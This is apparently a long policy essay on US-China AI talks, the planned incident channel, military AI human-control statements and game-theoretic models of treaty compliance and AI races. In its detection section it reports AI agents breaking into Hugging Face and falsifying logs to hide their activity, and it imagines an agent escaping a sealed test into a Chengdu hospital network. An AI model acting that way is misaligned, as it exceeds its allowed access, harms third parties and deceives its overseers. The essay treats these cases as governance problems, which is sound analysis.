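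That arrangement has advantages, since He and Bessent are senior enough to make decisions and already meet regularly. But the same round of talks covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, so a quarrel over any of these could hold up the AI talks. Washington had already suspended its technology deal with Britain, a close ally, over trade disputes that had little to do with AI.

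### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House published the results of the Washington summit late on September 25. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), which reproduces a Manila Times report, describes the summit as "short on breakthroughs" and notes that Beijing did not immediately comment. The Chinese foreign ministry later gave its own account. The American wording in the table comes from Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and the Chinese wording comes from The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

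| Item | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), a term both sides agreed to use | "AI" |
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Their subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

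The two governments openly disagree about the name. According to the White House, Xi accepted "super intelligence" (SI), but the Chinese account omits the term. Beijing had good reason to leave it out. The two names cover the same systems for now, but Trump has asked for a new legal definition of SI. If Washington adopted the meaning researchers give to "superintelligence", an accident with an ordinary model might no longer count as an "SI incident", and neither government would have to warn the other, a problem the Chinese wording avoids.

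The difference in dates is small but makes the promise harder to check. A meeting in October would have met the "by November" deadline, but the Chinese version puts the exchange in November itself. In a third version, reported by the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the two sides agreed only to meet in the fourth quarter, which runs to the end of December.

It was also not clear to everyone which meeting would be the first. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, apparently counting the September talks between Bessent and He. But on October 8, a Bloomberg journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the "first" meeting of the new dialogue would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the journalist to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

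A more important disagreement is about the dialogue's purpose. On September 28 a reporter asked another foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo answered that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). For China, the talks are therefore an addition to global rules, while for the Trump administration, which rejects UN control of AI, they are closer to a replacement.

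Neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz points out that it is also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other.

### Bessent's plans for the dialogue

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said its purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He listed three subjects.

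Each government is to use the new channel to tell the other promptly when something serious goes wrong. Press accounts of the speech consistently described the channel as unfinished. Sputnik wrote that the two countries "are establishing" it, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) says they "plan to" do so.

**Testing.** Some of the planned exchange on testing models before release would be easy, since the allied institutes already publish guidance on running automated tests. The work that led to repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 would be much harder to discuss, because the testers relied on confidential details of the companies' defences. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a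 significant step, because exchanging testing methods does not oblige any developer to use them.

**Human judgement.** Bessent also expected the two sides to share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He did not specify what this meant, and it could be anything from a manager approving an AI agent's purchases to an officer approving a strike.

ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan for the dialogue did not include a commitment to slow AI development. Bessent warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said their interests would not always coincide.

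### Shenzhen and the missing November exchange

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the meeting, The Straits Times expected them to try to make progress on setting up the hotline. There is no public sign that they did.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for stronger communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, and that plan might eventually include both.

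Trump told NBC News that he and Xi thought some framework for AI would be good, at least at a minimal level. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not got into definitions, according to *Trump* (2026), a Reuters report in the Danish newspaper B.T. The next day he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). His tone was friendlier than in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. But neither government has published a rule that came out of the meeting. The most specific result was Bessent's oral report that humans should take part in military decisions made by AI.

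The meeting also took place three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report in Mint, says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. The Treasury, which leads the safety talks with Beijing, therefore also helped write restrictions that Beijing opposes.

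It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for November 27 after several rounds of in-person and online preparation on the agenda and attendees. No other outlet seems to have published that date, and on November 24 Caixin still gave only the month. As of December 4, neither government appears to have announced that the meeting had happened or that the channel was operating.

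The two sides may have met quietly, so the silence doesn't prove that the meeting was cancelled. But the Commerce Ministry took only days to announce the September talks, so a week without an announcement is some evidence of a delay. Alternatively, both governments may count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue, and VOA had expected the next round "around or during" the summit there. In that case they kept the date, but there is no public evidence that they exchanged testing practices.

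### An example: a break-in at a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills in a computer system that the company believes is sealed. The agent gets onto the internet and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, which nobody at the company intended. What would have to happen before the channel could help?

**Detection.** Either side could notice first. The hospital might see strange logins coming from an American cloud provider, but it could not easily tell an AI agent from a human criminal or an American spy. The company has the agent's records, but they help only if someone reads them and they are accurate. A real case suggests that neither is certain. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying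 logs. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. With a similar delay in the Chengdu case, Chinese investigators could spend four days wondering whether the American government had attacked a hospital.

The consultant Paul Triolo wants mandatory reporting by AI companies in place first, because the US government can't warn Beijing about an incident it hasn't heard of. The federal government's current arrangements with developers are mostly voluntary. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but those reports go to a state agency, and a network break-in that injured nobody might not qualify. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators only hours to report serious security incidents. Beijing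 could therefore easily learn of the break-in before Washington did, and might accuse the US before the US could warn it.

Experts who spoke to VOA differ on the threshold for using the channel. Triolo thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country is a likely trigger. By that test, the Chengdu break-in counts as soon as the agent is inside the network, even if it only reads a staff rota. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic damage. His example is a hospital that has to shut down because an AI system attacked its network by accident. By his test, Washington would have to call if the agent disabled the admissions system, but probably not if it entered the network and left without causing damage.

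Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The Chengdu case would be an accident, but Beijing could not know that at first.

If every unauthorised access counts as an incident, the people staffing the channel could receive so many minor notices that they miss a serious one, and companies would have a strong reason to interpret "access" narrowly. If only serious harm counts, the warning may arrive after the hospital has closed its emergency department. A sensible compromise would be an early technical notice for any break-in and a call between senior officials if services fail or patients are in danger. The two governments have not announced anything so detailed.

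Nobody has said publicly who would staff the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out two days before the Shenzhen meeting that official statements did not identify the staff or what would follow an alert. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but a finance minister and a vice premier are not the obvious people to discuss server logs in an emergency. Triolo suggests that technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies could do it. The US unit that was CAISI until this autumn would be a natural choice, since it already tests models and knows the developers.

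Sisson says both countries' leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. An incident at one hospital probably would not qualify, but an agent spreading through hospitals across a province might.

The American caller could safely share that an agent run by a US company was responsible, along with when it entered the network, which internet addresses it used and whether the company has shut it down. This would let the hospital check its own records and look for copies the agent had left behind. The company would want to withhold the model's parameters and the details of its monitoring, and the hospital doesn't need either.

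It is harder to decide how to share the flaw that let the agent in. The hospital needs to know about it to fix it, but American hospitals may run the same software, and Chinese state hackers could use the information to attack them. The least bad option is probably to tell the software's maker first and give Beijing a temporary fix, such as switching off one function, until a repair is ready. Chinese officials have a similar problem, because describing exactly what they had seen might reveal how well they can monitor foreign traffic.

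Even a complete and honest message might not persuade the listener, because a government that had hacked the hospital deliberately would also blame a runaway agent. According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". If the caller warned Beijing promptly and the agent then stopped when the caller said it would, that would be better evidence than a denial after Beijing had complained.

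### Useful first step or empty promise

LaRoche nonetheless considers a hotline potentially "a step in the right direction", and the hospital example supports his view. A hotline would at least give Chinese officials an explanation to check, so they wouldn't have to guess at American intentions from the attack alone. Neither country would need to trust the other much or give up any lead in AI to get this benefit.

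Other supporters value the talks themselves. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. He also suspects that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation awkward for both. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the most realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

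The objection is that none of this limits AI companies, which can train the same models on the same chips and release them on the same day whether or not the channel exists. The duty to warn, if the two sides ever define one, would begin only after something had gone wrong. Neither government seems to be moving toward firmer limits. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States "must stay ahead". Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow the talks, but calls a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

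The channel might also fail when the two countries need it most. Under a 1998 agreement on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air, the Chinese and US armed forces hold regular meetings. Those meetings stopped in August 2022, in the same dispute over Taiwan that cut off the military hotline, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. The two sides have met twice a year since then, and held talks in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. But a break-in at a Chengdu hospital would have been far more dangerous in August 2022 than in November 2026, and a call about it then might have gone unanswered.

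I find both arguments persuasive because they concern different things. A working channel could reduce the chance that an accident turns into a confrontation, which is a good reason to build one, but it would not slow or narrow China's AI development.

The channel could indirectly make Chinese developers more cautious. If Beijing needed reliable warnings to pass on, it might require its AI companies to monitor their agents more closely and report serious failures quickly. American companies could face the same duty. Neither government has announced such a requirement as part of the agreement.

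## Statements on military AI and human control of weapons

The incident channel is meant for accidents with civilian AI. China has come closer to accepting a rule in its statements about weapons. It endorsed a general text on military AI in 2023, and in 2024 Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit is right, Xi has now accepted a similar rule for other major military operations. Russia has not joined any of these statements, and none is legally binding.

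| Text or understanding | Date | United States | China | Rule on human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Humans stay responsible and accountable |
| Political Declaration | February 2023, revised that November | Led | Did not endorse | A responsible human chain of command |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Human control of all actions concerning nuclear use |
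| Biden–Xi statement, Lima | November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | AI supports human judgement and does not replace it |
| Shenzhen understanding | November 2026 | Reported by Bessent | Not confirmed | Humans take part in military decisions, or in major ones |

### The Political Declaration

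The United States released the first version of its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. Depp (2024) writes in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that it essentially repeated existing American policy and that no other country publicly signed it. The United States then negotiated a revised text, which had 47 endorsements by mid-November 2023, according to Vergun (2023) in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, and 54 by March 2024. China, Russia and North Korea were not among the endorsers in Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use*, and none of the three is known to have joined since.

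Under the revised text's ten measures, militaries should adopt the principles, check that their AI complies with international law, and have senior officials oversee the systems whose failure would matter most. They should give each system well-defined uses, test it rigorously for those uses, and make its design auditable. They should take appropriate care, reduce unintended bias, and train the people who use or approve AI so that they don't trust it uncritically. They should also be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves unexpectedly.

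The measures are worded as things states "should" do, but the endorsers also declare that they "will" implement all ten, which is a firmer commitment than in most of the civilian declarations. States still have flexibility because oversight, care and safeguards need only be "appropriate". None of the measures requires a person to approve a particular attack. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the declaration covers more than weapons, including software for payroll and promotions. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the text.

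The negotiators removed an important provision from the first version, under which states were to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Depp attributes the removal to signatories who thought agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would make the weapons seem legitimate.

An endorser that complied would publish its policy on military AI, review and test its systems, and train its officers. Outsiders can check whether it publishes, since endorsers promise to announce their commitment and release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but they can't check much else. Steene and Jenks say the clause on auditing applies only to a state's own defence personnel and does not give anyone outside its defence establishment a right to inspect.

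The Declaration probably required little change from the United States. Steene and Jenks trace its clause on bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and they cite the Pentagon's existing reviews of autonomous weapons as an example of the senior oversight it calls for. The Declaration may have required more of smaller endorsers that had no policy of their own.

American officials tried to put the Declaration into practice. In March 2024 the State Department brought together 161 participants from 60 countries, who planned three working groups chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Madeline Mortelmans, a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2024) that it was important that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". It is unclear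 what the groups have done since Trump returned to office. The A Coruña text of February 2026 lists recent developments in the field, all at the UN or in a commission linked to the summits. The list omits the Declaration, which is weak evidence that the work has slowed.

### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which is open to countries that would not sign an American text. China attended the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, and joined the United States and about sixty other countries in endorsing its Call to Action. Every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia endorsed it, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*.

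Sources disagree on whether China signed the Hague text. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a 2026 Reuters report published by The Straits Times, states that China signed neither the Hague text nor the Seoul one. Reuters' 2023 report *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* lists China as a signatory at The Hague, as do several other accounts.

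The Call to Action asked much less of its signatories than the Declaration did. Its clause on human control, as quoted in Courthouse News, is that humans should "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when militaries use AI. This is mainly a rule about accountability, so a commander could let a system choose its own targets and still comply by accepting responsibility for what it hit. Human rights experts complained at the time that the text did not address AI-guided drones, and China recommended working through the UN instead.

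In Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed a Blueprint for Action. Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that China was among those that did not. The Blueprint restored the nuclear rule that had been dropped from the Declaration. According to Fortune (2024), it called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. That clause may be why China did not endorse the Blueprint, but the idea of human control can't have been the only reason, because Xi accepted a narrower version of it two months later.

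The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and both the United States and China declined to sign its declaration. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at the summit. By July, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 signatories, including three countries with nuclear weapons (Britain, France and Pakistan) but not the United States, China or Russia.

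The text, which REAIM (2026) published in full, is more practical than its predecessors. It invites states to keep audit trails, review new weapons for legality, and consider naming one official to coordinate responsible use of AI. It also suggests that states voluntarily share their risk assessment methods, visit each other's facilities, and consider "crisis-communication arrangements" to prevent unintended escalation. It has no nuclear clause. It lets the degree of human involvement depend on the context, the task, and even the operator's fatigue, which is sensible but gives outsiders almost nothing to measure.

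Much of this repeats the Political Declaration, including its provisions on training, legal review and testing within defined uses. The United States refused a text that largely matched its own, which suggests that it objected more to the setting than to the contents. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were also uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear being the only ones to observe them.

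### Lima and the decision to use nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, near the end of Biden's term. The White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The two presidents also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but that commitment is too vague to test.

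This statement is the best evidence of a Chinese promise in the record, because both governments published it in similar terms and it concerns a specific act. It also showed a change in what Beijing was willing to say in public, since China had stayed out of the Seoul text and Washington was struggling to get Beijing to discuss nuclear arms at all.

The Lima promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the clause in the first American draft also covered the actions that inform a decision and carry it out. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. Suppose that software now did Petrov's job and reported an attack with high confidence, leaving a president eight minutes to respond. The president would still make the decision, as the Lima promise requires, but would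 base it on the software's assessment.

Compliance would mean that every Chinese and American launch procedure lets a person prevent the launch. American policy already required human control, and Britain, France and the United States had affirmed this in a joint statement, which called the commitment "consistent with long-standing policy". There is also no public sign that Xi gave up a plan to automate the decision, and few leaders would want to leave one so important to a computer.

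The promise could matter more as China's nuclear forces grow. The Pentagon expected China to have over 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, up from 500, and to keep many of them at higher readiness. A government whose forces can launch within minutes is under more pressure to automate its warnings and its response, particularly if, like China, it has pledged never to strike first and so expects to launch only after being attacked. It was unclear in 2024 whether the statement would lead to talks on the subject, and none seem to have followed.

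### The Shenzhen understanding

Two years later Bessent described a much wider rule, but with much weaker evidence behind it. No written statement from the Shenzhen meeting includes it, as VOA confirmed, and in his CNBC interview Bessent worded it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
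- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are three different rules. An officer might send two hundred armed drones to enforce a blockade, order them to attack any ship that crosses a certain line, and leave them unsupervised for six hours. If humans must take part in any military decision, the officer has broken the rule, because nobody is involved when a drone picks a ship. If a human only has to be involved in launching a major operation, the officer has complied by giving the order. If AI must not be autonomous in major military actions, compliance depends on whether sinking one ship is a major action.

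Bessent did not define "major", and it is unclear whether some of the most likely uses of military AI would count. An AI agent that shuts down an air-defence network may not injure anyone, but it could be the first attack in a war. Warships already have automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles, because people react too slowly. A ban on any military decision without a human would outlaw those modes, which neither navy would accept. Bessent's narrower wording is therefore probably closer to what the presidents discussed, if they discussed it in any detail.

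A human who is involved in a decision may still contribute little to it. An officer who approves forty targets in ten minutes, for example, has an average of 15 seconds to judge each one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its opponents. He said commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make.

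The Chinese account uses a broader phrase about human control of AI and commits Xi to less. Rediff (2026), relaying Xinhua, presents it as something Xi urged on Trump and does not mention Trump agreeing. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports that Xi had already called for AI to stay "under human control" at the White House in September, in remarks about the technology in general.

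Xi may have agreed to a military rule that Beijing preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have mistaken a familiar Chinese phrase for a promise about armed forces. The public record doesn't show which happened. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side had explained by the end of November how the rule would work. A nuclear launch would count as a major operation on any reading, so the understanding, if real, includes the Lima promise and extends it to conventional war.

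### Why a breach would be hard to see

In the blockade described earlier, the crew of a ship attacked by one of the drones could not tell by watching whether an operator or the software had chosen their ship. The drone would fly the same way in either case. Radio silence would suggest that nobody was in control, but the operator might have given the order before the link went down. The drone's software and the records of the unit that launched it would show who or what chose the target, but its military would be very unlikely to hand them over.

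Missile silos take months to build and can be counted in satellite images, but a military could remove the requirement for human approval by changing a setting, then restore it before anyone asked. Spies might find out, but their governments would often keep quiet to protect the source. Compliance with the Lima promise is even harder to observe, because a breach would consist of a classified procedure and there has been no nuclear launch to examine.

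Outsiders therefore have to look for indirect signs, such as a new military directive that cites the understanding or a weapons programme that changes because of it. Neither government appears to have announced anything of the kind after Lima or Shenzhen. The most relevant American news points towards more autonomy. Frudd reports that on September 30, 2026, seven weeks before Shenzhen, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The command wouldn't necessarily break Bessent's rule, since its officers could approve every strike, but there is no public sign that the understanding has affected the plans for it.

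A US law would be easier to check than either understanding. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement as the American military adopts AI. Congress had passed neither by late November. Such a law would not bind China, but it would show the Chinese government what the US government thinks "involved" means.

### What a statement of existing doctrine is worth

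One can defend these statements while conceding that they mostly record what both militaries already meant to do, as Depp roughly does. He thought removing the nuclear clause from the Political Declaration would hardly affect American policy, and he warned that talking only to countries that already agree "does little to change behavior". He still wanted the nuclear powers to adopt the clause, because few uses of AI are as consequential as its use in nuclear command.

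The case for promising human control is strongest for nuclear weapons. If American commanders believe that no Chinese computer can launch a missile by itself, a strange signal from a Chinese base will frighten them less, and they will have less reason to automate their own response. The same is true of Chinese commanders. The promise can have this effect without changing anyone's plans, but only if the other side believes it. It also gives officials who oppose automation something to cite when a general asks for a faster system.

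On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first issued jointly in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the reaffirmation "positive" but said "we need much more than rhetoric", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. The promised dialogue would be an obvious place to write down the Lima rule and ask Russia to accept it, but the newspaper's account of the declaration does not mention AI in nuclear command.

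In a conventional crisis, a promise of human control could make things worse. Suppose a Chinese drone malfunctions near Taiwan and fires on an American destroyer. If both presidents have said that a human takes part in every decision to fire, Washington has more reason to think somebody ordered the attack, and Beijing's claim of a malfunction sounds like an excuse. The promise helps only if the two militaries can also talk quickly and have agreed on how to report a malfunction. Xi asked for part of this in September, saying the two militaries should keep up regular dialogue and strengthen crisis communication, according to NDTV Profit's *'Always Under Human Control'*. Bessent's account of Shenzhen includes no procedure for reporting a weapon that has acted on its own.

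## Theories of when an agreement restrains a rival

No court can punish the United States or China for breaking a promise about AI, and outsiders might not notice the breach. Yet governments keep many agreements that nobody enforces. If they comply because they fear retaliation, an AI agreement needs a way to detect violations quickly. But even perfect compliance would be poor evidence that an agreement restrained them if they promise only what they already planned to do.

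### Retaliation and the speed of detection

The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the United States and China agree not to train AI models above a certain size without outside tests. In each round, say three months, each government either complies or cheats. From best to worst, a government's payoffs are T if it cheats alone, R if both comply, and P if both cheat. Complying alone is worse than all three. Each government therefore does better in any single round by cheating, although both prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating.

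Repetition can change this because the victim can retaliate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Each side may refrain from shooting down the other's satellites because it could lose its own in return. The threat of retaliation works only if governments care enough about later rounds. The discount factor, d, measures how much they care. It is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round, and it lies between 0 and 1. It is lower if a government is impatient or expects the deal to collapse soon anyway, perhaps after an election.

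A government that always complies gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Suppose instead that it cheats, and that after k rounds the other side finds out and abandons the deal for good. The cheat gets T for k rounds and P from then on, a total of [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k]/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the other side finds out after one round, d must be at least 0.5. If it takes two rounds, d must be at least 0.71, the square root of 0.5.

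For a government whose d is 0.6, complying is worth 7.5 in total. Cheating is worth 6.5 if discovery takes one round, so the government complies. If discovery takes two rounds and nothing else changes, cheating is worth 8.9, so the government cheats.

Cooperation on AI may be harder to sustain than in this example. If a secret project could produce a lead so large that cheating while the other side complied was worth 20, d would have to be at least 0.89 even if the cheating were discovered after one round. A big enough lead might also leave the victim unable to retaliate, and then the model would no longer apply.

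A victim might also mistake an accident, such as an AI agent escaping its developer, for a deliberate breach. If it then abandoned the deal for good, both sides would lose the deal's benefits. A milder rule would be to suspend the deal for two rounds and then resume it. This deters less, so with the same payoffs and discovery after one round, d would have to be at least 0.62. A working incident channel could make mistaken retaliation less likely.

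Two governments also have to agree on a deal before either can enforce it. Fearon argues that nearly all cooperation starts with a bargaining problem, in which several deals would benefit both sides but they disagree about which is best. Neither knows the worst terms the other would accept. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, each has more to lose by cheating, but also more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will live with them for longer. That may be part of why Washington and Beijing have yet to define an AI incident, though mistrust could cause the same delay.

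### The selection problem

In the 1990s a group of scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, argued that fears of cheating were exaggerated. They found that states mostly complied with treaties and that punishment contributed little to their compliance. When states did not comply, the usual causes were vague wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes they could not control. They recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness.

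In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states' good record of compliance might only show that they choose easy treaties. They imagined a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still plays few wrong notes, possibly because it has switched to simpler music. They proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. Depth is also the test of whether an AI agreement constrains a rival.

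Deeper treaties usually need harsher punishments because countries can gain more by cheating. In a numerical example from Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of suspending the treaty for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of ending it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

The history of arms control gives this argument some support. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required more of its parties, and they broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were nearly 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit, and a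 Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced.

The treaties from the end of the Cold War fit the theory less well. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapons, and the START treaty of 1991 cut the nuclear warheads it covered by 40%. Neither had provisions for punishing a breach. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was disappearing, so these cuts may have been less of a departure than they looked. That explanation is more convincing for START than for the 1987 treaty, which was signed four years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

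Another of their cases is more useful for AI. From 1954 to 1978, limits on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea had little success. A new rule then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors can see whether a ship has the tanks, but not what it discharged at sea weeks earlier. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule about chips and data centres, which inspectors can also see, rather than one about how developers or commanders behave.

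Several of the AI texts look shallow by this standard, including the Political Declaration on military AI and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which mostly recorded existing policy.

Even a shallow statement that only records existing intentions can inform the other side, set expectations and prepare for a later deal. Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with shallow agreements, but they object to treating compliance with them as evidence that states would keep demanding ones. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) describes then-recent research suggesting that international law and institutions matter, after decades in which realists, who emphasise state power, had dominated the field.

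Information matters most when neither side wants to cheat but each fears that the other will. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 5, cheating alone at 3, mutual cheating at 1 and complying alone at 0. Each would then prefer to comply if it thought the other had more than a one-in-three chance of complying. A statement that raised both sides' estimates from 20% to 40% would move them from cheating to complying, without either giving up anything it wanted. The decision to automate a nuclear launch could be such a case.

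The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear limits in their Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) credit such work with helping to facilitate later arms control agreements.

Supporters can always say the later deal is still coming, which weakens this defence. The record on AI so far is not encouraging, because the risk thresholds planned at Seoul never appeared in the Paris statement.

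### A race in which everyone can lose

In the compliance model, a party that breaks the agreement gains until someone catches it, but an AI developer that cuts corners on safety may also cause a disaster that harms everyone, including itself. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between developers who face this risk.

Each team in their model has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

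Armstrong and colleagues then look for the level of safety at which no team gains by changing its own. Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, every team chooses complete safety.

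The table shows the chance of disaster that follows from their formulas when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

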